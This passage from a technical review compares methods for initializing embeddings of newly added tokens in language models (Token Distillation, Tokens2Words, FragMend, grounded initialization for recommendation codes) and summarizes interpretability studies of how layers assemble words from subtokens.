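| Next-token training, new vectors only | 63.0 | 59.4 |
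| Token Distillation | 64.6 | 74.4 |
| Token Distillation with scaled next-token training | 64.7 | 83.3 |

ZeTT isn't in the table because hypernetworks existed for only three of the models. On those three, it averaged 65.0 on multiple choice, compared with 65.9 for distillation, and 74 percent on definitions, compared with 84 percent. ZeTT produces the vectors in under a minute, but only after its hypernetwork has been trained on 3.2 billion tokens, about a thousand times as many as distillation used. In a single run on the three models, starting distillation from ZeTT's vectors raised the multiple-choice score from 66.3 to 66.8.

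### Why the two tests look so different

A model with random vectors for the new words can define practically none of them, yet it loses only 9 points on multiple choice. Most of each question is still old tokens, since the added words shortened the texts by only 7 to 10 percent. A question about a patient taking furosemide may describe the symptoms in ordinary words, and the model only has to rank the listed answers, which it can often do without understanding the drug's name. In the definition test, the prompt gives no clue to the word's meaning apart from its vector.

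On a scale where random vectors score 0 and the original subtokens score 100, next-token training of the new vectors gets 61 on multiple choice and 62 on definitions, and distillation gets 79 and 78. The subtoken mean gets 37 and 19. It may do better on multiple choice because a vague sense that a word names a drug is enough to eliminate some answers but not to explain what the drug does.

The definition test also has weaknesses. It uses one prompt and a yes-or-no verdict from another language model, which accepts incomplete definitions if they are specific and on topic. As a check, the team had this judge compare the original models' definitions with themselves, and it labeled them as matching in at least 99.4 percent of cases. This rules out gross errors in judging similarity, but the judge could still be too lenient about correctness.

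### The tied model that failed

Plain distillation produced no correct definitions in Llama-3.2-3B, the tied model that wrote the same token every time because of one overlong vector. Yet plain distillation scored 56.2 on multiple choice, compared with 56.6 for next-token training. Adding an output row doesn't change the order of the old tokens, so the same listed answer stays the most probable. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss a failure that makes the model useless for writing.

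Adding next-token training fixes this, because it also trains the vector as an output row. Whenever an old token is the correct next one, the gradient lowers the new token's logit, which keeps its vector from growing without limit. The ordinary next-token loss is usually much larger than the distillation loss and would dominate the sum, so Dobler and colleagues multiply it by

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{distillation}}{\mathcal{L}_{next\text{-}token}}$$

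and treat $\alpha$ as a constant when computing the gradient. The two terms then have equal size at every step. With this scaling, Llama-3.2-3B defined 79.5 percent of the words correctly.

That one model accounts for the whole rise in the average from 74.4 to 83.3 percent. Over the other seven models, plain distillation averaged 85.0 percent and the scaled combination 83.8 percent. Next-token training is a useful safeguard in tied models, but it shows little sign of improving how well the layers read the new vectors.

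### Damage to the old embeddings

Many developers begin an expansion by freezing the layers and training all the embeddings, old and new. In the biomedical test, this scored 59.8 on multiple choice, compared with 60.8 when the new tokens were left at the subtoken mean. But it raised the share of correct definitions from 18.6 to 33.3 percent. The new vectors had improved, but the old embeddings had deteriorated, which affected every question.

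The short snippets probably made this worse. Each was chosen because it contained a new token, so the old embeddings adapted to a small, unusual sample of text. Dobler and colleagues expect less damage when developers train on ordinary text, where new tokens are rarer. Freezing the old embeddings avoids the problem, and it raised the next-token score to 63.0.

Lampinen and McClelland found that new vectors can do some harm even when everything else is frozen. After training on ten sentences with a new word, their model's perplexity on ordinary text rose by up to 1 percent because it predicted the new word too often. Mixing in 100 sentences without the word cut the increase to at most 0.06 percent. Input-only distillation can't cause this problem in an untied model, since it doesn't train the output row.

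### Phrases, French and Arabic

A single vector can also represent a whole phrase, though less reliably. Dobler and colleagues added names, concepts and sayings such as "spill the beans" as single tokens and asked eight models to define them. The models averaged 90.0 percent correct with the original subtokens, 6.7 percent with the subtoken mean, 54.1 percent with next-token training and 64.6 percent with distillation. ZeTT scored only 15 to 28 percent on the three models with a hypernetwork. Minixhofer and colleagues trained it without tokens that cross word boundaries, which may explain the low scores.

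In French, distillation removed almost all of the loss. The team added about 11,600 whole words to four models and tested the models on multiple-choice questions. The average score was 73.2 with the original subtokens, 61.5 with the subtoken mean, 70.8 with next-token training and 72.9 with distillation. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher with the distilled tokens than with its own tokenizer (72.9 to 72.1), but that gap is small enough to be chance, and the paper doesn't report the spread of the French scores.

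Those tokens were all whole words. Developers who want shorter sequences also add word fragments, which are harder to represent because their meaning depends on the surrounding text. A second French test used 5,000 tokens chosen only for compression, with 100 snippets for each. The new tokens made the sequences about 20 percent shorter. Llama 3 8B scored 72.2 with distillation and 66.5 with next-token training, compared with 72.1 with the original tokenizer.

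Arabic was harder because Mistral-7B's tokenizer covers it badly. After Dobler and colleagues added 1,000 tokens, most tokens in an Arabic text were new, so the hidden states being matched in distillation depended on many unfinished vectors at once. They recommend training each vector separately in such cases. They also ran a short round of further training on about 260 million tokens, which updated the first and last layers as well as the embeddings.

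| Input vectors | Frozen layers | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Original subtokens | 47.4 | 46.9 |
| Subtoken mean | 36.2 | 45.4 |
| Next-token training | 40.6 | 46.1 |
| Token Distillation | 44.2 | 47.5 |

Distillation scored 8.0 points higher than the subtoken mean with frozen layers and 2.1 points higher after further training. Frozen tests measure how good a vector is at the start, so a large advantage there may matter much less to a developer who plans to train the model. Distillation still reached the original model's score, and the texts stayed shorter.

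### Matching early layers is enough

The distillation target can be a layer before the last. When Dobler and colleagues varied the target layer in the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, matching the hidden states after layer four of 32 already gave good results. Scores fell slightly as the target approached the last layer, perhaps because the final hidden states are specialized for predicting the next token. They found the same pattern in Llama 3.1.

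If later words have nearly the same hidden states after layer four as in the original run, the remaining layers start from nearly the same information about those words. The new token's own position still differs, and later layers keep attending to it, so an early match doesn't guarantee an identical result. But a match does suggest that the model combines much of the subtokens' information in its early layers, as studies of detokenization have also found. Stopping at layer four would also make training much faster, because the forward and backward passes could skip the other 28 layers.

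### Reading a word and continuing after it

A model can represent a new token's meaning correctly and still generate the wrong text after it. Linder (2025), in the KTH master's thesis *Vocabulary expansion through optimal initialization*, added 800 programming terms to DeepSeek Coder 7B. Linder's method also compares the old and new tokenizations, but it matches next-token probabilities instead of hidden states. Linder excludes the new tokens from the comparison because the original model has no logits for them.

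When asked for a function that calculates the Fibonacci sequence, the model with frozen layers wrote a suitable one but named it "fibonaccionacci". The old tokenizer splits "fibonacci" into "fib", "ona" and "cci", and the model continued after the complete word as if only "fib" had come before. A model with next-token training wrote the name correctly.

Linder attributes the error to frozen layers trained to process the word as several tokens, but the loss itself may be the cause. As the thesis describes it, the method also matches the model's output at the new token with its output at the first subtoken. The right continuation of "fib" is the rest of the word, so this would train the model to repeat the ending after "fibonacci". Consistent with this, vectors learned from a random start ended up most similar to the first subtoken's embedding, while next-token training moved them towards the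 last subtoken's. The output after the last subtoken, "cci", would be a better target.

Token Distillation doesn't make that comparison, but it has a gap at the same place. Its formula leaves the new token's own position unpaired, so the loss never directly trains the prediction of the next word. The definition test doesn't check that prediction either, because "is defined as" comes between the new word and the model's answer.

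Linder also criticizes Token Distillation for neglecting output embeddings, since a model that reads "numpy" as one token but writes it as two processes different tokenizations in training and use. Linder initializes each new output row as a copy of the first subtoken's row, then trains it by next-token prediction. After further training with small matrices added to the layers, the best version solved 28.5 percent of about 1,950 programming problems, compared with 26.0 percent for the original model and 23.6 percent for the same procedure with input vectors trained by next-token prediction.

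The thesis concludes that its method beat the original model by a statistically significant margin, but its table gives a p-value of 0.084, above the usual threshold of 0.05. When Linder trained all the layers' parameters, the two expanded models solved the same number of problems. Many failures on one of the two benchmarks occurred because models wrote an explanation instead of code, which has little to do with the new vectors.

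### Words the model doesn't know

Distillation's success shows that one input vector can carry most of what a frozen model computes from several subtokens. It doesn't show that the model can learn a meaning it lacks, because the target comes only from the model's own run on those subtokens. For the name of a footballer who became famous after pretraining, the hidden states might contain little beyond the information in the sentence itself. Dobler and colleagues state that the method generally doesn't apply when the original model can't process the word meaningfully, as with a completely unseen language. It also works less well for short pieces such as "ed" and "fer", which have no stable meaning to copy.

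Next-token training doesn't depend on prior knowledge of the word. Lampinen and McClelland tested it on words their model had never seen, using an LSTM, an earlier type of network that reads text one word at a time. They chose 100 words that each appeared 20 times in a collection of about 40,000 sentences, and removed every sentence containing those words before training the model. Then they trained each word's vectors on ten of its sentences and tested them on the other ten. Perplexity fell by about 11 percentage points more than when they averaged the vectors of the surrounding words. The result was about as good as including the ten sentences in the original training.

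Most of the gain came from the output side. In an earlier test with fewer words, training only the input vector on one sentence brought almost no improvement, and training it on ten sentences still helped much less than training the output vector. The model had mainly learned where the word was likely to appear, and much less about what the word implied for the rest of the sentence. Lampinen and McClelland suggest that the other words in a sentence already convey much of that information, and that the frozen layers may need to change before they can pass it on efficiently.

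The removed words were ordinary English words, such as "wheat", "museum" and "golf", and the model's training data included plenty of text on related subjects. Lampinen and McClelland expected the method to fail when the context itself is unfamiliar. For example, a model trained only on English would have difficulty learning a German word from German sentences, because its frozen layers couldn't interpret the surrounding words.

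## Studies of internal activations: how layers assemble a word from its pieces

Token Distillation copies the effect that "pal", "at" and "able" have on later words, without locating the layers that combine them into a word. If one of the hidden states already represents the whole word, a developer could convert it into the new token's embedding. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for such hidden states, mainly in Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers.

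The idea that early layers combine subtokens into words dates back to at least 2022. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "detokenization" to Elhage and colleagues, who that year found neurons that responded to "Libertarian" although the tokenizer had split it into "Libert" and "arian". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) points out that Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which is "north" or "east". The model must have learned what the four pieces mean together. Kaplan's team calls all the words a model has learned this way its inner lexicon.

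### Telling words from nonwords

Kaplan and colleagues first tested whether the hidden state at a word's last subtoken reflects that the pieces form a word. They took 10,000 English words that Llama 2 splits into two to four tokens. They made nonwords by shuffling the pieces between words, keeping each piece in a position where it normally occurs, so that "ing" stayed at the end. For each layer, they then classified a fifth of the items as words or nonwords, using the labels of each hidden state's four nearest neighbours among the remaining items.

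In the first few layers, the probe's accuracy was close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. It rose between layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89 percent at layer 13. The real words that the probe mistook for gibberish were often rare, such as "Unitarianism", and the nonwords it mistook for real words often looked like them, such as "nonwith".

A model could do well on this test just by recognizing pieces that often occur together. To rule this out, the team repeated the test on the second-to-last subtoken of longer words, and accuracy reached only 61 percent. That result doesn't rule it out, because a model that has read only as far as the "at" in "palatable" has seen only part of the familiar sequence, so accuracy should be lower whether the model recognizes words or just familiar sequences. The probe also doesn't show which word a hidden state represents.

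### Reading the word off the hidden state

Kaplan and colleagues tested words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, such as "cats", because each has its own embedding to use as a reference. They split these words at random into two to five pieces, for example "ca" and "ts", and kept the 100 preceding tokens as context. After each layer, they compared the hidden state at the last piece with all of the model's input embeddings. The test succeeded if the best match was the embedding of the original word. This is a variant of the logit lens, which normally uses the output embeddings to see which token a model is about to predict.

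From layer 8 onwards, the best match was usually the original word. The success rate peaked at just over 80 percent at layer 15 and then fell, possibly because later layers prepare the next token. The test succeeded at one or more layers for 93.2 percent of the words. For misspelled words such as "develoment", which the tokenizer splits into "de", "vel" and "oment", the best match was the correctly spelled word about 40 percent of the time at the most successful layer, and 66 percent of the time at one or more layers.

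In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in newer models when they split entire questions into single characters. They counted an original token as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any position in the text. At the best layer, the models recovered 51 to 97 percent of the tokens. The researchers then removed the part of the hidden states that pointed towards each word's output embedding. Accuracy fell substantially when they removed it from the early layers onwards, but changed little when they started in later layers.

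The recovery rate alone doesn't predict how well a model handles split text. On a set of easy science questions, Qwen2.5-7B recovered 54 percent of the tokens and lost 2 points of accuracy when its input was split into single characters, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 70 percent and lost 36 points. Llama's early layers recovered only about a quarter of the tokens, and later layers recovered most of the rest, perhaps too late to help.

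### Patching a hidden state into another prompt

"Palatable" has no embedding of its own to compare with, so it needs a different test. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that copies a hidden state from one run of a model into a second run with a different prompt. The text the model then generates shows what it can decode from that vector. One example decodes the hidden state at the last token of "Alexander the Great" layer by layer. The early layers yield Great Britain, later ones yield the Great Depression, and Alexander appears only after that.

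Kaplan and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" and replaced the input embedding of X with the hidden state from the last subtoken of a word. To pass, the model had to write the complete word, so for "palatable" it would have to produce "pal", "at" and "able" from one vector. With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, it succeeded for 64 percent of multi-token words, although it had never received such vectors as input during training. For 77.4 percent of the words, it succeeded with the hidden state from at least one layer.

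Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that the layers after the patch can add information, so success doesn't prove that the vector contained everything the model wrote. This matters less for vocabulary expansion, because a new input embedding passes through the same layers and the developer only needs to know whether those layers can use it. But repetition is a narrow test of that, since a model might be able to spell a word without knowing what it means.

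A model can also fail to repeat a word that it knows, so the 22.6 percent may overstate how many words are missing from Llama 2's inner lexicon. In a similar test by Mehta and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B passed less often than the pattern across model sizes would suggest. They examined 40 Gujarati words and found that for nearly half of them, the model had at some layer started to reason or followed invented instructions instead of repeating the word.

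Feucht's team studied the same question by looking for information that disappears. They trained linear probes to identify, from a hidden state, the token at that position and the tokens just before it. In the early layers, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply at the last subtoken of a multi-token word, but not at other tokens. Yet Llama 2 could often write out all the pieces from that one hidden state, so the layers probably replace the list of pieces with a representation of the word, from which later layers can recover the spelling. They tried to use this drop in accuracy to list the words in Llama 2's lexicon, but their method found fewer than 2 percent of the multi-token words in the test documents.

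### Removing the updates that carry the word

Kaplan and colleagues compared the updates from the feed-forward steps with the input embeddings and found the correct word in an update a few layers before it appeared in the hidden state. This suggested that the feed-forward steps supply the word.

To test this, they split words before a common ending, such as "eat" and "ing", and found the updates whose best match was the whole word. Only about 5 percent of layers, or one or two of the 32, had such an update. Setting these updates to zero reduced recovery of the word from 85 to 18 percent, while removing the same number of random updates had little or no effect.

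The test is partly circular, because the team chose updates that pointed towards the word's embedding and then measured how often the hidden state pointed towards that same embedding. Another experiment avoids this by checking whether the model can still use the word. The model had to name the capitals of countries whose names are single tokens. It got 95 percent right with the names intact and 88 percent with each name split in two. With the split names, removing random updates lowered accuracy to 74 percent, and removing the updates that carried the country's name lowered it to 41 percent. The random removals show that some of that loss is general damage, but the extra 33 points suggest that the model needs the assembled name to retrieve the capital.

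### What attention contributes

Attention has to bring in a word's earlier pieces before a feed-forward step can use them. Kaplan and colleagues found that in layers 1 and 2, the second piece of a two-token word attends to the first more strongly than a single-token word attends to the token before it. From layer 3 to layer 17, it attends less strongly. Kamoda and colleagues found signs of this attention between pieces in GPT-2's parameters, without running the model on text. Some first-layer attention heads match pieces that belong together. For "tarian", the strongest match in one head is "Liber", and for "iens" it is "sap", as in "sapiens".

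Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the two operations with pairs of artificially split words. For each word, they measured the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the last piece, near the end of Llama2-7B, and the state for the same word as a single token. "Poor", split into "po" and "or", scored 0.91, while "error", split into "err" and "or", scored 0.48. Both words end in the same piece, so the difference must come from what attention brings from the first piece. They then copied the second layer's attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, which moved the final hidden state towards "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, this change closed 53 percent of the gap to a normal run on the word that supplied the attention output.

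In pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1 percent of the gap, because the output was almost the same in both runs. Copying the output of the feed-forward step in that layer closed 53 percent. The attention signal only weakly resembles the finished word: the three attention heads that contribute most write vectors with an average cosine of 0.05 to the word's embedding. The feed-forward step combines this weak signal with the last piece to form the word.

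The model can fail to reassemble a word even when the split looks sensible. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model continues with words such as "technology", as it does after the unsplit word. When the split is "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word such as "draft" or "diet".

Kaplan's team describes the feed-forward step as retrieving a stored word, while Busigin and Pinter argue that it computes the word continuously. When Busigin and Pinter multiplied the step's output by factors from 0 to 4, the similarity changed smoothly, with no threshold. But they scaled the output after the step had run, so the effect would also be gradual if the step retrieved a stored vector in an all-or-nothing way. Scaling the attention signal that enters the step would be a better test. The two views are also closer than they sound, since Kaplan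 and colleagues call the lexicon "soft" and allow that a word may combine several vectors from more than one layer.

Under both accounts, a new token's vector has to start out roughly equal to the representation that the layers would have assembled from the word's pieces, but the average of three input embeddings is taken before any of that assembly happens.

Most of the assembly takes place early. Busigin and Pinter could close 80 percent of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. They found the same division of labour in all twelve models they tested. Assembly took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position. This fits Dobler and colleagues' good results from matching hidden states after layer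 four. However, Busigin and Pinter's method works only for words that already have a single token, so it can't confirm that models assemble words like "palatable" the same way.

### From a hidden state to new embeddings

Kaplan and colleagues turned these findings into a way to add tokens, which later work calls Tokens2Words. For "palatable", it has four steps:

1. The model reads the word as three tokens, and the program stores the hidden state at "able" after every layer.
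2. The program patches each state into a repetition prompt and keeps the state $r$ from the earliest layer $\ell$ at which the model writes the whole word. If no layer works, the word doesn't become a token.
3. One linear map converts $r$ into an input embedding, and another converts it into an output embedding.
4. A short training run corrects both embeddings.

The maps come from the old vocabulary. The model reads each old token $t$ by itself, which gives a hidden state $h_\ell(t)$ to pair with its input embedding $e_t$. The program then looks for the matrix that best converts one into the other:

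$$T_{\ell,E} = \arg\min_{T^\top T = I} \sum_t \lVert T h_\ell(t) - e_t \rVert^2$$

The condition $T^\top T = I$ makes the map orthogonal, so it can rotate or reflect vectors but can't stretch them. If two words have similar hidden states, their new embeddings will point in similar directions. The team scales all the vectors to the same length before fitting the map, then gives each new embedding the typical length of the old ones. They produce the output embeddings the same way, with a separate map.

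This produces the starting vectors $\hat{e}$ and $\hat{u}$. The last step adds a correction to each:

$$e = \hat{e} + W_E\hat{e}, \qquad u = \hat{u} + W_U\hat{u}$$

Both correction matrices start at zero, and training adjusts only them. The paper calls the method "finetuning-free", meaning only that the layers and the old embeddings stay frozen. In Llama2-7B, the two matrices have a total of 33.6 million trainable parameters.

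The paper is also inconsistent about the amount of training data. Its main text gives 20 million tokens, while a footnote gives 10,000 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5.1 million. Four passes over the same sequences would explain the difference, but the paper doesn't mention any. Either way, training takes no more than 30 minutes on one GPU.

All new words share the same two matrices, so how freely training can move their vectors depends on the number of words. A matrix for 4,096-dimensional vectors can map up to 4,096 linearly independent vectors to any chosen positions. Training the matrices can therefore be as flexible as training each embedding directly when there are only a few hundred new words. With 10,000 words, the vectors can't all move independently, so each correction has to suit many words at once.

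### Accuracy with the new embeddings

The team tested the method on English Wikipedia, biomedical abstracts and Arabic Wikipedia. The candidates were multi-token words that appeared in the test text at least once for English Wikipedia, five times for the biomedical abstracts and 50 times for Arabic Wikipedia. About 10,100 of 14,100 candidates from English Wikipedia passed the patching test, as did 5,400 of 9,500 from the biomedical abstracts, but only 700 of 4,400 from Arabic Wikipedia passed.

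The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model's most probable next token was correct. The original model can't output the new tokens, so the first piece of the word, such as "pal" for "palatable", also counts as correct under one measure.

| Text and measure | Original model | Subtoken mean | Tokens2Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, new words: new token only | – | 7.1 | 17.1 |
| English, new words: new token or first piece | 32.2 | 17.8 | 28.4 |
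| English, all words | 52.2 | 47.3 | 51.9 |
| Biomedical, new words: new token only | – | 12.3 | 18.0 |
| Biomedical, new words: new token or first piece | 28.0 | 17.1 | 25.9 |
| Biomedical, all words | 51.7 | 47.9 | 51.1 |
| Arabic, new words: new token only | – | 11.7 | 40.2 |
| Arabic, new words: new token or first piece | 41.3 | 11.9 | 41.4 |
| Arabic, all words | 53.5 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

With Tokens2Words, overall accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the original model's on all three texts. New words were harder for the expanded model because it had to predict all of "palatable" at once, while the original model could start with "pal", which begins many other words.

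The subtoken mean did far worse in Arabic. Overall accuracy fell by 32 points, more than the 29-point drop on the new words, so the model's predictions of old tokens must have got worse too. A likely reason is that later positions attended to new vectors that the layers couldn't process correctly.

The comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of the subtoken mean, though. According to the paper, this baseline went through the same procedure, including the correction matrices. Because a matrix turns identical vectors into identical results, "hangover" and "overhang", which have the same subtoken mean, would keep the same embedding however long the training lasted. Training each embedding directly could separate them. The problem is worse when the pieces are single letters, as they probably are in much of Llama 2's Arabic, because averages of a few dozen letter vectors occupy only a few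 dozen dimensions, and multiplying by a matrix can't add any.

The new tokens shortened the texts by 10.5 to 14.5 percent, but the team had picked the words from the test texts, so other texts would shrink less. The Arabic score also covers only about 700 frequent words that Llama 2 could already assemble, so it doesn't show how the method would handle the other 84 percent of candidates, which the patching test had excluded.

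### Fourteen languages

In April 2026, Mehta's team tested Tokens2Words more widely, on seven languages in the Latin script and seven in other scripts, mainly using Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each language, the researchers added the words that passed the patching test, then trained the new tokens' embeddings directly, with everything else frozen. Training the embeddings directly removes the disadvantage that shared matrices impose on the subtoken mean.

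The hidden-state vectors still beat the simpler initialization rules in most non-Latin scripts, by about 20 points in several languages. The subtoken mean may have kept its lead in Latin-script languages because their words usually split into longer, more informative pieces, whereas Qwen's tokenizer can split a single Odia character into several bytes.

Tokens2Words also did poorly in languages that Qwen3 doesn't officially support, such as Amharic and Māori. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the model's hidden states for these languages are weaker, which would make them a poor source of embeddings.

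The choice of words to add also mattered. Developers usually use BPE to select the most frequent strings. At similar reductions in token count, words that had passed the patching test did better than the BPE selections, even when both sets of new tokens started at the subtoken mean. One explanation is that words the model already represents internally are easier to add. But BPE also picks word fragments, so the advantage may partly come from adding whole words.

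The benefit didn't extend to writing. In translation from English, scored by character and word overlap with a reference translation, the subtoken mean did slightly better than Tokens2Words in Odia (36.9 against 35.6) and Burmese (28.9 against 28.5). The original model scored higher than both, with 38.0 in Odia and 31.4 in Burmese. The researchers distrust such scores because they penalize valid synonyms, but the subtoken mean also did better than Tokens2Words in these two languages when a language model judged the translations.

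Output embeddings are harder to produce with this method. It converts a hidden state computed after the model reads the word, but an output embedding has to match hidden states computed before the word appears. A rotation fitted on old tokens may not correct for that difference well.

### Partial words

The patching test also detected partly assembled words. Qwen3's tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The model could repeat "Lay" from the hidden state at "ay" after the first layer, and "Layla" from the hidden state at "la" after the fifth. Mehta and colleagues found similar gradual merging in several languages, including Gujarati.

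Their method, FragMend, also adds these partial words as tokens. With a sample of only 1,000 text sequences, it found two to three times as many new tokens as Tokens2Words. But a fragment can occur in many words, and each occurrence gives a different hidden state. Using the state from the earliest successful layer generally worked better than averaging all the states. In Gujarati, for example, this raised the reading comprehension score from 50.1 to 55.0 percent. The earliest state may work better because it contains less information about the surrounding text. Excluding fragments shorter than three characters helped even more, raising the Gujarati score to 68.2 percent, because very short tokens often disrupt how the tokenizer splits other words.

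These are the final scores for eight of the languages. The reading comprehension score is the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, and topic classification uses an F1 score.

| Language | Reading: original | Reading: Tokens2Words | Reading: FragMend | Topic: original | Topic: Tokens2Words | Topic: FragMend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 90.6 | 89.7 | 89.9 | 84.9 | 84.1 | 83.7 |
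| Serbian | 90.2 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 85.2 |
| Hindi | 80.9 | 72.9 | 70.8 | 85.3 | 81.8 | 81.5 |
| Gujarati | 79.6 | 75.0 | 68.9 | 82.8 | 84.5 | 83.9 |
| Odia | 81.9 | 73.0 | 63.0 | 86.0 | 82.3 | 78.5 |
| Burmese | 76.0 | 72.8 | 61.6 | 81.9 | 82.6 | 79.6 |
| Amharic (unsupported) | 53.7 | 48.6 | 47.6 | 71.2 | 70.6 | 65.8 |
| Māori (unsupported) | 43.7 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 69.7 | 61.9 | 61.0 |

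The paper describes FragMend's losses compared with Tokens2Words as minor. That is fair for topic classification, where a few recognizable words can reveal the subject, but not for reading comprehension in Odia and Burmese, where FragMend scored 10 and 11 points lower than Tokens2Words and even further below the original model. A single vector taken from one occurrence of a fragment may represent its other occurrences poorly.

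Models also underused the new tokens when generating text. If the FragMend model had used its new tokens wherever possible, its Hindi translations would have needed 37.6 percent fewer tokens than with the original tokenizer. They needed only 12.4 percent fewer, because the model often still generated words in their old pieces.

### Words the layers can't assemble

A hidden state can supply an embedding for "palatable" only because the model learned during pretraining what "pal", "at" and "able" mean together. The rotation moves this representation to the input and output matrices but adds no knowledge about the word. Where the layers have no such representation, the method has nothing to reuse. This would explain its weak results in unsupported languages and the large share of Arabic candidates that failed the patching test. In the low-resource languages that Mehta's team studied, at least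 a third of candidate words failed the test.

Some of those failures may come from the test itself, and a better prompt could fix them. If the model really doesn't know a word, the developer can leave it split into its old pieces or train the model on text that explains it. A newly invented catalogue code is a more extreme case, because the hidden states of its old pieces could not represent its meaning.

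## Embedding geometry: new tokens that have no spelling

Recommendation models generate product codes made of tokens with names like "a_147". The original tokenizer splits such a name into a letter, an underscore and some digits, which don't describe the product, so the new tokens' embeddings have to get their meaning from another source.

### From a description to a code

Giving every product its own token would make the vocabulary enormous, so recommendation systems build the codes from a small set of shared tokens. In *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation*, a text encoder first turns an item's title and description into a vector $z$. Residual quantization then approximates $z$ in several steps. Each level $l$ has a codebook, a numbered list of vectors $q_1^{(l)}, \dots, q_K^{(l)}$. Starting from $r_1 = z$, the program picks the nearest entry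 and passes the remainder to the next level:

$$c_l = \arg\min_k \lVert r_l - q_k^{(l)} \rVert, \qquad r_{l+1} = r_l - q_{c_l}^{(l)}$$

Suppose $z = (5, 3)$ and the nearest first-level entry is $(4, 4)$. The remainder is $(1, -1)$. If the nearest second-level entry is $(1, 0)$, the third level receives $(0, -1)$. The indices of the chosen entries form the item's code, and each index at each level becomes a new token. Three levels of 256 entries can distinguish 16.8 million items with 768 tokens (Loveland, Collins and colleagues, 2026, *Preserving Item Semantics for Free*).

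The first token of a semantic ID gives the broad kind of product, and the later ones are corrections to it. In *LLMs Need Encoders for Semantic IDs Too*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the same correction means different things after different first tokens, but an embedding table returns the same vector each time. The model's layers learned during pretraining to handle the same ambiguity in word pieces such as "able", but they did not learn to combine item codes.

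### How identical vectors separate

Initializing new codes at the vocabulary mean protects the model's old predictions, but it gives every code the same vector. Two purchase histories of the same length then become identical inputs, and the model assigns all codes the same probability at the output.

Training can still separate them. Take two codes $a$ and $b$ with the same output row. After one step of gradient descent on the whole dataset, with step size $\eta$, their rows differ by

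$$e_a - e_b = \eta\left(\sum_{\text{target } a} h \;-\; \sum_{\text{target } b} h\right)$$

Each sum runs over the positions where that code is the correct next token, and $h$ is the hidden state at each position. The rest of the gradient is the same for both codes because their probabilities are equal, so it cancels. The rows therefore become different at the first step unless the two sums are equal.

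The problem is that the vectors first separate by how popular each code is. The model can't yet distinguish one history from another, so its hidden states are all close to some average $\bar h$, and the difference between the vectors for codes $a$ and $b$ is roughly $\eta(n_a - n_b)\bar h$, where $n_a$ and $n_b$ count how often each code is the target. The vectors can't encode what kind of product each code stands for until the hidden states differ, and the hidden states can't differ much until the input vectors do.

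Loveland and colleagues, most of them at Snap, derived the general version for $S$ training steps:

$$x_v^{(S)} = x_v^{(0)} + \eta\,(n_v - \bar n)\sum_{t=0}^{S-1}\bar h^{(t)} + \eta\sum_{t=0}^{S-1}\Delta_v^{(t)}$$

Here $x_v$ is code $v$'s output row minus the average row at its level, and $\bar n$ is the average count. The middle term pushes popular and rare codes in opposite directions. $\Delta_v$ contains everything else, including any difference in the contexts where a code appears. The equation assumes plain gradient descent and a separate output matrix, but the team's experiments used the AdamW optimizer and tied models. The team also acknowledges that the equation doesn't determine which term is larger.

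The experiments suggest that the learned vectors usually reflect an item's popularity more than its product category. They added item codes to Qwen3-1.7B for five datasets of purchases, games and films, and initialized the new vectors with the Hugging Face default, the mean of the existing embeddings plus slight noise. After fine-tuning, the three main directions of variation in the first-level vectors captured 80 to 88 percent of the variation in popularity, but only 2 to 22 percent of the variation in product category.

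### Three measures of geometry

*Grounded Token Initialization*, a paper from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and LinkedIn, uses three measures to examine what fine-tuning does to the new vectors. Pairwise cosine similarity compares the directions of each pair of vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The singular-value spectrum treats the new vectors as the rows of a matrix and measures how far they extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If all the rows are identical, only the first singular value is above zero.

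Effective rank turns that list into a single number. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, give the usual definition, apart from a tiny constant for numerical safety:

$$R = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

where $\sigma_k$ are the singular values. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while values of 37, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.4.

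After fine-tuning from the vocabulary mean or from random vectors, the similarities between codes were flat or noisy. Only grounded initialization, which the team proposes as a remedy, left visible blocks of related codes. Mean initialization also led to a lower effective rank than grounded initialization, because the singular values fell off faster. The team also correlated the similarities between the learned vectors with those between the original codebook vectors, and the correlation was highest for grounded initialization.

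The blocks are weaker evidence of meaning than they look. Tokens from the same level always occupy the same position in an item's code, so a model could produce blocks just by learning which tokens go in which position. The correlation with the codebook is a better test.

Effective rank also ignores scale. If all four singular values in the example were 0.001, the result would still be 4. Loveland and colleagues therefore warn that a tiny ball of random noise can score high on this measure. They instead use the geometric mean of the singular values, which depends on scale. It was 0.04 to 0.16 after fine-tuning alone, compared with 0.36 to 0.44 when they trained the new embeddings on product text before fine-tuning.

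### The grounding step

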